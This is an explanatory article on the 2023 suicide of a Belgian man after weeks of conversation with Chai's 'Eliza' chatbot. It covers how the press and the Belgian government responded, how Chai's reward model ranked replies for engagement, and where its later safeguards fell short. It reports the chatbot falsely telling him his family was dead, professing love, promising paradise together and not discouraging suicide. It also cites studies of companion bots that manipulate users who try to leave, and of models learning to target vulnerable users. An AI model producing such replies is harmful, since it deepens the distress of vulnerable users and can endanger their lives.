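# The Chai app's "Eliza" chatbot and the suicide of a Belgian man in 2023

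## The death, the newspaper report and the Belgian response

In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on Chai, an app made by the American start-up Chai Research. The newspaper La Libre Belgique made the case public on 28 March in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), which drew on an interview with his widow and on the saved conversations. The newspaper called the man Pierre and his widow Claire to shield their two young children.

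Eliza ran on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue the text it receives. Chai offered its model as a companion chatbot, meaning a friend, partner or character to talk to rather than a tool for getting tasks done. One model can speak as any number of characters, because each is only a persona made up of a name, some traits and some instructions that shape the replies. Users of the Chai app could write their own personas by filling in a form. *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023) describes its fields, which included a welcome message, a "memory" for lasting details such as the bot's attitude to the user, and a "prompt" that set the scene.

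The Chai app offered ready-made characters such as "possessive girlfriend" and "your goth friend", according to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023). The default bot was named Eliza, but a search for that name also brought up several user-made Elizas with different personalities. La Libre did not specify which one Pierre had talked to. Chai did not market the app as a mental health product. The app allowed 70 free messages a day and kept pressing users to subscribe for about €14 a month, according to an article in the Flemish newspaper De Standaard that circulated in English as *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*.

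The name recalls ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It picked a keyword from what the user typed and returned it in a simple phrase or question, as a psychotherapist might, and people still told it intimate things, as 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* recounts. The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to credit a program with understanding and feeling because its text reads as if a person wrote it.

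### What La Libre reported

Claire's father had seen Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School, on the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, where she called for more accountability from the companies behind systems like ChatGPT. He wrote to her about his son-in-law. She met the family and put them in touch with La Libre, and Claire talked to the newspaper for two hours. She wanted to keep the press away from her children and to spare other people what had happened to her husband.

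By Claire's account, everything had gone well until about two years earlier. Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector and had started a doctorate at his employer's urging. Then the results of a publication disappointed him, and he put the thesis aside. He turned to climate change with his usual thoroughness, reading whatever he could find and keeping the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* at hand. He withdrew from his family and became very religious. He stopped believing that people could solve the problem and placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. During a bad period a year earlier, long before he discovered the chatbot, Claire had pushed him to go to an emergency room. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything and, as she remembers it, called him "an original".

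Pierre began talking to Eliza six weeks before his death. He told Claire that it was a chatbot from an American start-up and that she need not worry. She paid little attention at first, then watched him type more and more frantically on his phone and laptop until he had time for nothing else. She compared Eliza to a drug in which he took refuge morning and evening. She and her relatives learned what the conversations contained only after his death, when they found the exchanges saved on his devices.

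The conversations began with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology could do about them. Eliza's replies nearly always went along with Pierre's reasoning, and they grew stranger over the weeks. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza told him they were dead. When they discussed whether he loved Claire or Eliza more, it replied, "I feel that you love me more than her". In other messages it promised to stay with him "forever" and to live with him "as one person, in paradise". Claire told the newspaper that the exchanges took on a mystical tone at some point, and that Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. La Libre also printed the last exchange, in which the bot brought up his wish to die and never tried to talk him out of it or direct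 him to help.

The ELIZA effect partly explains this. La Libre wrote that Pierre increasingly personified the chatbot, although he knew what it was and had explained this to his wife. The effect explains the chatbot's messages less well, because Weizenbaum's program could only repeat people's own words back to them, while Chai's model could add new material, including a false report that Pierre's family was dead.

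### What the evidence consists of

The excerpts printed in the newspaper are the most reliable part of the record, but they consist of only a few lines and one closing exchange from six weeks of conversation. The newspaper identified that exchange as the last but did not date the other lines, so readers cannot tell how long before his death Pierre received them. The excerpts show that the chatbot made a false statement about his family, professed love and promised a life together after death. The chatbot never explicitly tells him to kill himself in the printed lines, but it comes close in the last exchange, where it returns to the idea of Pierre joining it. In the same exchange, Pierre mentions an earlier suicidal episode, which he linked to a sign he believed Eliza had sent him. By then, the chatbot seems to have become part of his religious beliefs.

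La Libre's description of the rest depends on its journalists' reading of logs that have never been made public. They wrote that Eliza "never contradicted him" and "seemed" even to push him into his worries. De Ketelaere, who also read the logs, broadly supports their account in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), an interview that La Libre ran the same day. She said that the early exchanges were fairly standard, but that the conversation later carried on as if nothing had happened after the word suicide came up. She also noticed messages in which Eliza claimed to remember earlier talks, and one about separating his mind from his body. De Ketelaere was hardly a neutral reader, since she was by then close to the family and suspected human manipulation behind the messages, but anyone with the logs could check what she reported.

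Claire's belief that Pierre would still be alive without the chatbot is an opinion. She knew him better than any journalist could, but she did not see the chats as they happened over the six weeks. La Libre reported that a psychiatrist Pierre saw occasionally agreed with her, but it neither quoted the doctor nor gave the doctor's reasons. The remark about sacrifice appears in La Libre as Claire's description of what she had read in the logs. The newspaper printed no message in which Pierre or the chatbot brings up the idea.

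### How the story changed in the retelling

Later accounts of who proposed what gave the chatbot a steadily larger role. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* stayed close to the original account. It attributed the remark about sacrifice to the widow, and reported that Pierre proposed the sacrifice and that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him. But it made small changes, describing Eliza's line about love as an attempt to convince him, and the psychiatrist he saw now and then as the one who treated him. De Standaard also reported that Pierre suggested the sacrifice, and added that the chatbot "seemed to encourage this".

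Vice wrote without hedging that the chatbot had encouraged Pierre to kill himself, citing his widow's statements and the logs. In *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot*, for the website Futurism, Landymore wrote that it had urged him "repeatedly" and that this led him to propose sacrificing himself. The later *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide*, on the Philippine site Inquirer.net, said the chatbot, rather than Pierre, had suggested the sacrifice. The AI Incident Database, a reference work that researchers consult, gives a similar version in its one-line description for *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*, which says Eliza encouraged him to die for the health of the planet.

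La Libre, as well as the foreign outlets that rewrote its story, made stronger claims about Eliza's role than its first report had. On 31 March, three days after that report, Lovens (2023) wrote in La Libre, in *Des risques majeurs pour l'humanité*, that Eliza had incited Pierre to join it in the afterlife by ending his life. The first report, from the same newsroom with the same logs, said only that Eliza had done nothing to prevent the death. The stronger wording may rest on messages in those logs that La Libre never printed. It may also be a simplification that crept in as the story was retold that week, or one reading of the last exchange.

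Some press reports also misidentified the technology behind Eliza. La Libre's introduction described Eliza as a chatbot using "ChatGPT technology", while its interview with De Ketelaere, published the same day, correctly named GPT-J, an open-source model from EleutherAI on which Chai had built its own. The Brussels Times ran the story under a headline about exchanges with ChatGPT, and on 29 March corrected its statement that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had developed the technology. The AI Incident Database still lists the old headline. The timing contributed somewhat to the confusion, because in the same week Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and more than a thousand signatories called for a six-month pause in the most powerful AI research.

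### Verheyden's doubts and the question of cause

Tim Verheyden, who covers how technology and social media affect society for VRT, published an explanation of why his newsroom had not reported the story first. VRT and the magazine Knack had both known about the case for weeks before La Libre's report, but neither had managed to examine the suicide and its link to the chatbot objectively. According to Verheyden, other journalists had not managed to do so either.

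VRT had been preparing its own interview with the widow, and its journalists sent background questions to the intermediary, an AI expert whom the family had contacted. They asked about the company behind the chatbot, whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have had a psychosis, and whether he was taking psychotropic medication, which can affect behaviour. The intermediary rejected the questions as intrusive and sensational. VRT was told that what mattered was not the man's case but how to prevent a repetition, what safety systems to build, how to give such chatbots a higher legal risk rating and how to educate people with little technical background. Verheyden thought those were good subjects but that the questions still needed answers. VRT withdrew from the interview, by which time it was no longer welcome.

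He cautioned that La Libre had published only a very small part of six weeks of conversation, and that a direct link between the conversations and the suicide remained hard to prove. In his view, the excerpt showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped the man, and he wondered whether anyone should expect software to do that. He accepted that a chatbot could refer people to suicide prevention services and that this safeguard was missing. Chai began adding a crisis message only after it learned of the death. He was bothered by how hard people were pushing a story that he found a little too simple.

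The family's refusal was understandable, because they wanted to protect two small children and a dead man's diagnosis and prescriptions are very private. They answered every question in La Libre's interview, according to the newspaper, which reported the emergency-room visit, occasional visits to a psychiatrist and two years of worsening anxiety. This resolves one of VRT's questions, since Pierre clearly had difficulties before he used Eliza. The public still knows nothing about any psychosis or medication, except that one emergency doctor prescribed no treatment a year before.

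Landymore raised a similar concern, noting that the story rested mostly on the widow's word and that grieving people look for explanations. This slightly understates the evidence, since journalists had read the chat logs. But the concern does apply to the widow's claim that Pierre would still be alive without the app, because nobody can observe what would have happened to him without it. Judging that claim would require knowing how ill he was when he started using the app and how such an illness usually progresses, both of which VRT was asking about.

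The conversations could have made Pierre worse whether or not they caused his death. Someone already heading for a crisis may reach it sooner, or hold his beliefs more firmly, because a program keeps agreeing with him. The published material offers some evidence of this. Eliza told Pierre that his family was dead when he had already cut himself off from them, and promised him paradise when he had turned to God and AI for rescue. Claire also saw him withdraw further as the weeks went by. But heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause, since a person may talk to a chatbot more as his condition worsens, and undated excerpts cannot separate the two. Dated logs, read alongside his medical history, might. Even so, it is hard to see the printed replies as harmless to someone in Pierre's state.

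If he had been diagnosed with psychosis, it would be more plausible that he was in danger even without Eliza, but replies that endorsed his beliefs would also have been more dangerous to him.

### The Belgian response

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's State Secretary for Digitalisation, spoke with the family in the week before La Libre's report, and on the day it appeared he called the death a serious precedent. According to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he said it was essential to identify who was responsible for what in such an event, and that using a technology could not excuse "content publishers" from their responsibilities. That term fits Chai awkwardly, because no one writes or approves a chatbot's replies before the user reads them. Michel also announced a working group to study the European Union's draft AI Act and propose changes to it. In the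 longer term, he wanted the public to better understand how algorithms affect their lives.

De Ketelaere compared chatbots with medicines, which companies must test for side effects before selling them, and said that Eliza should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up. She called for awareness campaigns for the general public, doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists. She also wanted the European Commission to move chatbots of this kind from what she called the "acceptable risk" category to "unacceptable" or "high risk". The EU's draft AI Act sorted AI systems into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk. It banned systems at the top level but let high-risk systems stay on the market if their makers met a list of requirements.

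Dewitte, at KU Leuven, went further than most in linking the chatbot to the death. He told the newspaper Le Soir, in remarks quoted by Vice, that there was an extremely strong emotional dependence, "to the point of leading this father to suicide", and that the conversation history clearly showed a lack of safeguards. Lovens reported on 31 March that about fifty Belgian academics had called on the EU's member states and parliamentarians to strengthen the AI Act.

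The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Compte rendu intégral* (2023) shows that Michel brought up the case again on 7 June, when a member of the Chamber's justice committee asked him about ChatGPT and privacy. He said that he had met the family, that their story had touched him deeply, and that he could understand the experts who wanted a six-month moratorium on the riskiest forms of AI. He pointed out that the EU member states' position on the AI Act predated ChatGPT, so he wanted to reopen the debate on risk levels in the coming negotiations with the European Parliament and make it a priority of Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in early 2024. He had also proposed a European agency for algorithms, and he mentioned a Belgian task force on AI threats and an awareness campaign that was about to start.

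He did not mention the working group. No report, proposal or list of members from the group can be found in public sources, so it is unknown whether it changed Belgium's position. The Chamber's economy committee held a hearing on the ethics of AI that September, and the speakers included representatives of KU Leuven, Amnesty International, Microsoft and the data protection authority. The short printed report, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Les aspects éthiques et sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), does not mention Pierre's death.

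Dewitte and De Ketelaere decided not to wait for a new law and filed their complaint with the Belgian data protection authority on 15 April under the GDPR, the EU's existing privacy law. They argued that Chai had no valid legal basis for processing what users told its chatbots, that its privacy policy left out required information, and that the app had no real means of checking a user's age. Dewitte's *The risks of AI companion chatbots* explained the reasoning. The draft AI Act did not class companion chatbots as high-risk, and he expected no enforcement of the Act before 2026. The European Parliament's version would have placed duties on the makers of underlying models such as GPT-J, but it did not deal with companies that adapted those models into companions afterwards.

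A second complaint, dated 3 June, went to the federal economy ministry. In *Klacht met betrekking tot de chatbots aangeboden door Chai Research Corp* (2023), the Safe AI Companion Collective, which had formed around the two complaints, treated the app as an unsafe product under Belgian consumer law. That law requires producers to ensure reasonable safety under foreseeable use, and the group doubted that Chai had carried out any risk assessment before release. It also objected to Chai marketing the bots as friends without adequate warning of what they might write. The group wrote that the interaction had contributed to Pierre's suicide and asked the ministry to open an investigation. Neither the ministry nor the data protection authority appears to have published a decision.

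## How Chai trained its chatbots to keep people talking

Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai, told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's GPT-J for Pierre's death, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Chai described much of that work in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), a paper from March 2023, the month La Libre broke the story. The researchers, who included Rialan and fellow founder William Beauchamp, wanted to build chatbots that hold people's attention and bring them back to the app. The paper is unusually open about the method, but Chai released it half-finished. Some results still read "X%", and the text contains a reminder to explain one experiment.

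Chai first trained GPT-J further on fiction. It then trained a second, smaller model to predict whether a user would keep talking. Each time the user wrote, Chai used this second model to choose among several possible replies.

### Fiction and personas

GPT-J's model card, *GPT-J-6B*, warns that the model may produce harmful or offensive text and that nobody should deploy it without "fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation". Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower body of text. Chai got bland replies when it fine-tuned on standard conversation data, and more captivating ones when it used novels, screenplays and other literature. The paper links to a public model called lit-6B, whose training text consisted of two gigabytes of light novels, erotica and annotated literature, according to PromptLayer's *lit-6B*, a third-party summary.

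Characters in fiction declare love, become jealous and promise to meet again after death, so messages like the ones Pierre received about love and paradise would be ordinary in a romance novel. A model fine-tuned on such books learns to write a plausible next line of the scene. This kind of training does not teach it to treat a user's real despair differently from a character's.

Chai's *Prompting Guide*, an undated manual for developers that is probably later than the case, describes the text sent to the model to give a chatbot its persona. The text opens with an instruction to play a named character and stay true to it. Next comes the persona's "memory", then an example conversation in the character's voice, and finally the real conversation, which the model continues. Only this text separates one character from another, so a creator who writes a clingy example conversation will tend to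 get a clingy bot.

### How Chai scored replies

The second model, the reward model, was a version of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model from OpenAI. It took in the latest part of the conversation together with a possible reply, and returned the probability that the reply was engaging:

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the chatbot's $i$-th reply, $u_{1:i}$ are the user's messages up to that point, and $r_{1:i-1}$ are the chatbot's earlier replies. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the reply is engaging and 0 otherwise.

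A reward model needs many labelled examples, and paying people to label them is slow and expensive, so Chai took the labels from what users did. Chai said on its blog that it treated a reply as showing signs of being bad if the conversation ended there, the user asked for a new version, or the user rewrote it by hand. The app was sending more than 70 million replies a day, which gave Chai about 6 million endings and 14 million requests for a new version.

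In the simplest scheme, a reply counts as good if the user writes again and bad if the conversation ends there. Chai also tried stricter versions, in which the user had to send at least $K$ more messages. For a conversation with $T$ replies, the rule is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le T-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > T-K \end{cases}$$

The ranges printed in the paper overlap by one reply, apparently by a slip, and this version follows the authors' explanation in words.

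Suppose a user complains about a terrible day, the chatbot asks what happened, and the two go back and forth until the chatbot's fifth reply suggests calling the user's sister. The user closes the app and calls her. With $K=1$, the rule labels the first four replies 1 and the fifth 0. With $K=2$, which worked better in Chai's tests, it labels the fourth 0 as well. The labels would be the same if the fifth reply had been dull and the user had left out of boredom, so they don't distinguish a reply that sends someone to get help from one that bores them.

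When a user wrote to the finished system, the chatbot drafted $N$ different replies and the app sent the one with the highest score:

$$r_i = \underset{r \in S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; R(r), \qquad S = \{r_i^1, \dots, r_i^N\}$$

Chai normally drafted four replies at a time. Drafting 16 made conversations about 14% longer, but it took more computing power and risked slowing the app. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

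Suppose that a user writes late at night that everything feels hopeless and nobody cares. The replies and scores below are invented.

| Possible reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "You still have me. Nobody understands you the way I do. Do you feel it too?" | 0.88 |
| "I'm so sorry. Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight?" | 0.71 |
| "That sounds hard." | 0.52 |
| "Everyone has days like that. Good night!" | 0.18 |

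The app would send the first reply. A real reward model might have scored the second higher, since people tend to answer questions. But the formula doesn't include the user's welfare, and if people often put the phone away after replies like the second one, training on that data would lower the scores of such replies.

Chai trained the reward model on many users' conversations, so Pierre's own behaviour would have had almost no effect on it. But heavy users probably had disproportionate influence. On 25 October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The dataset had one row for every chatbot reply, so a person who chatted all day could supply hundreds of good labels for each bad one. Irvine and colleagues mention no correction for this.

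They also assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer. That is reasonable, but people also keep writing for other reasons. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the bot replied with an ordinary farewell, they sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it replied "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative farewell, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Under Chai's simplest rule, all of those farewells would count as good replies.

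The same researchers tested the Chai app and found manipulative replies to 27 of 200 goodbyes (13.5%), compared with 59% on PolyBuzz and 26.5% on Character.ai. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five mainstream companion apps in the study, although Flourish, a wellness app, gave none. The results do not support the idea that Chai's training had made its bots unusually clingy by then, but the researchers ran the tests two years after Pierre's death and did not examine how any of the apps trained their models.

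### What the live tests found

Chai's everyday yardstick was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sent per conversation:

$$\mathrm{MCL}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} |C|$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of conversations and $|C|$ is the number of user messages in one of them, so three conversations of 4, 10 and 40 messages have a mean length of 18. Chai left out conversations of more than 100 messages because a few very long ones made the average unstable. This excluded the people who talked to the bots most from the main measure of success, and Pierre may well have been one of them by the end.

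To test a reward model, Chai randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without it and compared conversation lengths over at least twelve hours. A reward model trained on 12 million rows to predict whether the conversation would continue made conversations 50.9% longer. One trained on the same amount of data to predict whether the user would ask for a new version made them 20.6% longer. The abstract gives a figure of "up to 70%", which is higher than any in the paper's tables.

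Chai then ran a longer test of the promising models to measure retention, which its blog called the company's "north star metric". It split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and counted how many were still using the app thirty days later. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
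| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Chai did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many more users stayed. If 10 in 100 new users had stayed without a reward model, a 30% improvement would mean 13 stayed with one. Still, users were assigned at random and the groups were large, so the choice of replies very likely made more people stay.

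The longest conversations did not bring the most people back. This is partly to Chai's credit, because users who ask for a new version of a reply usually disliked the first one, and avoiding such replies comes closer to giving people what they want than prolonging the chat does. But giving people what they want can be harmful. Someone who firmly holds a false belief might well regenerate replies that question it, and if enough users did so, the reward model would learn to avoid disagreement.

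Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, regenerated replies, star ratings and retention, but not users' distress, the rate of harmful replies or how often the chatbot agreed with delusions. It is also unknown which version of the model Pierre talked to, or whether a reward model was choosing its replies. Their paper therefore cannot explain any particular message from Eliza, but it does show that Chai was selecting replies for engagement around the time of his conversations, and that it judged the results by how long people talked and whether they returned. Chai's follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), still measured success by retention, and added the average time each visitor spent on the app.

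### De Ketelaere's theory of human manipulation

De Ketelaere suspected something more deliberate, telling Lovens that someone was obviously having fun with Pierre through the chatbot. She pointed to Eliza's claim to remember earlier talks, and to exclamation marks and lines such as "Oh, God no…" and "Work sucks", which she thought a traditional chatbot would not write. She had also followed the developers' online discussions and described the scene as the dark web. One developer used the name "Pervert Bully", and others had left mobile numbers on WhatsApp.

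Her own research weakened the theory. She learned that the rules did not allow developers to type replies in real time, although they could insert dialogue from human conversations and give a bot traits such as "jealous", "controlling" or "loving". Chai's documentation is consistent with those options. Besides the persona form, Chai offered programmers a software library for writing bots as code that receives a message and returns a text, so a developer could have written some lines in advance. On the library's public download page, Chai invited developers to join it on WhatsApp and Discord, which suggests a more ordinary explanation for the phone numbers. The people she found were probably hobbyists building bots openly, though some of them were unpleasant.

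The style of the messages does not require a human author either. Characters in novels often exclaim and complain about work, and a model trained on novels will do the same. To refer to past events, the model could draw on the persona's "memory" field and whatever part of the conversation it received with each new message. It could also make up a shared past. De Ketelaere was right that such claims mislead users, but a language model can produce them without a human writing them.

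Someone at Chai or among its users must have written Eliza's persona. They would normally have done so before Pierre opened the chat, and for anyone who might open it. That is a much weaker influence than a stranger manipulating one vulnerable man, though it could still matter a good deal if the persona told the bot to be possessive or devoted. The persona's text would show whether it did, and Chai's server records would show whether anyone had interfered with the replies, but neither is public.

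### Later experiments on training for approval

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured some effects that Chai had not. In *PRISM-X*, they fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ratings that people from many countries had given to chatbot replies. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the same people chatted with the tuned and untuned models without knowing which was which, and preferred the tuned ones. Another AI model graded the replies on scales from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which included claiming shared experiences and acting like a friend. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after accounting for the length of the replies.

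Those shifts are modest, and they come from training on ratings, not on whether people kept talking. But they arose without anyone asking for a flattering or affectionate chatbot, and people still preferred the tuned models when they talked about their emotional wellbeing, a subject absent from the training data.

Averages can also hide what happens to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This training changed the models themselves, whereas Chai's published method only chose among replies its chatbot had already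 drafted, so it was probably less able to produce such behaviour. If it did, Chai's tests would have been poorly suited to detect it, because a harmful pattern confined to one user in fifty barely changes an average over 10,000 people.

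## The safeguards Chai added and how well they worked

### The crisis message

Until the last week of March 2023, the Chai app did not direct users to help when they wrote about suicide. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reports that, at the end of the week before La Libre's report, the newspaper sent Chai's co-founder Rialan a screenshot of one of the company's bots encouraging its journalists to kill themselves. Rialan replied that Chai intended the bots as friends and never meant to harm anyone. A few days later he sent a screenshot as proof that the app had been showing a warning since Monday, 27 March. La Libre published its report on Tuesday, 28 March. On Thursday, 30 March, Beauchamp told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that Chai had "worked around the clock" on the feature from the second it heard about the death.

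Beauchamp did not say when that was. Two Belgian newsrooms had known about the case for weeks, so a journalist could have told Chai well before the Monday, but the company may have found out only when De Standaard contacted it. It's therefore unclear whether the death or the screenshot prompted the work.

Beauchamp described the new feature as "a helpful text underneath" any discussion of something unsafe, like the notices on Twitter and Instagram. In an example he gave Motherboard, a user asked a bot called Emiko what it thought of suicide. Emiko replied that it was "pretty bad if you ask me", and a hotline appeared with the reply. Chai did not explain what triggered the message.

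The crisis message appeared below the bot's reply but did not change the reply itself, so a helpline could appear directly under a message encouraging the user to die. The comparison with social networks is a little too generous to Chai, because Twitter and Instagram put such notices beside things other people have written, whereas Chai's own model wrote the bot's replies. A user who trusted the bot more than the people around him might well ignore the notice.

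Pierre would probably have seen the message at least once, because De Ketelaere found the word "suicide" in his conversations. But much of what later worried his family was about sacrifice and paradise, which a system that checked only for explicit words could have missed.

### What journalists found when they tried the app

De Standaard ran its test before the change. Its journalists created a bot named Shirley and wrote to it as a depressed person would. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, but moments later encouraged suicide. No warning appeared in that conversation or in their earlier ones about suicide. The app had a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could turn off.

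Motherboard tried the app after Chai had added the crisis message, and a bot still gave very harmful information about suicide. The article describes the test inconsistently, first as needing "very little prompting" and later as involving an explicit request for help to die. Motherboard also doesn't report whether the crisis message appeared during the test. If it did, the feature was working as Beauchamp had described and the bot's reply was still harmful.

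One harmful reply is enough to prove that the app could produce one, and Motherboard's result shows that the March change had not prevented this. Estimating how often it happened is much harder. If each conversation of a given kind has a probability $p$ of producing a harmful reply, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1 in 1,000 conversations produced a harmful reply, a journalist who tried five would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing one, and a journalist who tried 500 would have a 39% chance. Finding one quickly would therefore suggest that such replies were fairly common, but neither newsroom reported how many conversations it had held.

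The two tests also can't be used as a before-and-after comparison, because the journalists used different bots and asked for different things. De Standaard's messages were closer to what a person in distress might write, although its journalists had chosen Shirley's personality themselves. A proper comparison would send the same scripted messages to the same bots many times, with and without the safeguard, and count the harmful replies. De Freitas and colleagues later ran a similar test on companion apps, but with goodbyes instead of suicidal messages.

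### The April 2023 moderation paper

*Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) looked at whether moderation makes people enjoy a chatbot less. The researchers, who worked for Chai, gave five versions of the chatbot to separate groups of new users and compared 30-day retention, which they used as their measure of enjoyment. Three of the versions had learned from replies that users had rewritten by hand.

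| Version of the chatbot | Safety score | 30-day retention, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J trained further on novels (baseline) | 50.5% | – |
| Baseline, then safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safer literature, then users' rewrites with unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Safer literature, then all users' rewrites | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All users' rewrites, plus a filter during chats | 62.2% | +34.5% |

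The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same underlying model. Adding the filter raised the safety score by 16.5 points and kept about 5% more users. Lu and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error, so the retention gain could partly be chance, but there is no sign that the filter drove people away. This weakens the commercial excuse for leaving a chatbot unfiltered. It is unclear exactly what the filter blocked, because the paper describes it as rejecting "user responses", which could mean messages from users or replies to them.

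Removing unsafe rewrites from the training data improved safety but reduced retention. The version trained on all the rewrites scored 24.5 points lower on safety than the one trained on the filtered set, but kept about 6% more users.

The researchers concluded that retention peaks at a safety score somewhere between 62.2% and 70.2%. But they compared five versions that differed in training data as well as safety score, so their results cannot establish this. Even if the range is correct, a score that maximizes retention might not keep users safe.

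The bigger problem is that the filtering may not have covered self-harm. Chai cleaned the training data with OpenAI's moderation tool, which sorts harmful text into categories. The paper lists hate, sexual content and violence, along with narrower versions of each, but not self-harm. Chai's June paper lists self-harm as one of the tool's categories, so the researchers either left it out of the filtering or forgot to list it.

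They scored the finished chatbots with a different program, toxic-bert, which had learned from online comments that people had labelled as insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful. For each version they took $N = 10{,}000$ replies and calculated

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G(\hat{y}_n)$$

where $G(\hat{y}_n)$ is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that reply $\hat{y}_n$ is unsafe. Three replies rated 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would average 0.4 and give a safety score of 60%.

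A message that affectionately invites a user to die could score very well on this measure. Eliza's promise that it and Pierre would live "as one person, in paradise" contains no insult, obscenity or threat, and out of context it sounds romantic. The formula also scores each reply without the message it answers, so "Yes, I think you should" gets the same rating whether the user has asked about buying a bicycle or about ending his life.

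Averaging also hides rare dangers. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 replies went to suicidal users, and toxic-bert correctly gave each of those replies the worst possible rating instead of the best. The overall score would fall by only 0.2 points, so a chatbot could fail every suicidal user and still rank as the safest of the five.

### The June 2023 safety framework

Two months later, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) described a broader system. Before a new persona went live, Chai fed it thousands of past conversations, ran a sample of its replies through an automatic safety classifier, and discarded the persona if it did badly. The platform also blocked unsafe images and logged every conversation. Staff reviewed conversations from time to time and could trace what had happened when a user flagged a reply.

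Screening personas this way is a good idea because it tests what the character writes, and a harmless description can still produce a possessive or cruel character. But the test can only catch what the classifier recognises. If Chai used a classifier like toxic-bert, a persona that lovingly encouraged a user's delusions could pass. Old conversations are also a poor test of how a persona would behave in a long relationship, where its earlier replies have shaped what the user believes.

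Chai had too many conversations for its staff to review. Lu and colleagues put the platform's traffic at about 2 million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or a billion words in total. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than 8,000 people working eight-hour days, and De Standaard had reported that Chai had only a handful of employees. Staff could only read a tiny sample or wait for users to complain. Pierre regarded Eliza as a confidante, so he was unlikely to report it.

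If Chai was already keeping these logs in early 2023, it had a dated record of Pierre's conversations, which the public does not have.

To measure progress, the researchers counted words. They compiled a list of words related to hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and calculated what share of the words in each day's conversations were on it:

$$\text{daily score} = \frac{\text{words on the list}}{\text{all words}}$$

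If 30 words in every 1,000 were on the list, the score would be 0.03, and a lower score is supposed to mean a safer platform. This time the list included self-harm, but counting words does not distinguish encouragement from help. "If you are thinking about suicide, please call someone" contains at least one word that is probably on the list, while the promise of paradise contains none. A bot that changed the subject whenever a user mentioned suicide would lower the score.

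The share of listed words fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and the researchers concluded that their model was "safe to be deployed in real-world settings". The decline doesn't establish that, because it shows only that one kind of language became rarer, and the paper sets no level at which the platform would count as safe. The paper also gives no separate figure for self-harm, so the whole decline could have come from less sexual language.

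The timing is even harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Pierre's conversations took place after the October 2022 update, when the measure had already improved twice. It improved again in March 2023, but a timeline on Chai's website shows that the company also deployed a reward model that month to choose among four possible replies. Any change in the language could have come from that model as easily as from a safeguard.

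Neither paper mentions Pierre's death or the crisis message. According to the June paper, the platform went live on 5 May 2022, so it ran for almost eleven months without the only safeguard Chai is known to have built for suicidal users. Chai had the conversations it needed to study whether that safeguard worked, and such a study would have been more useful than either paper.

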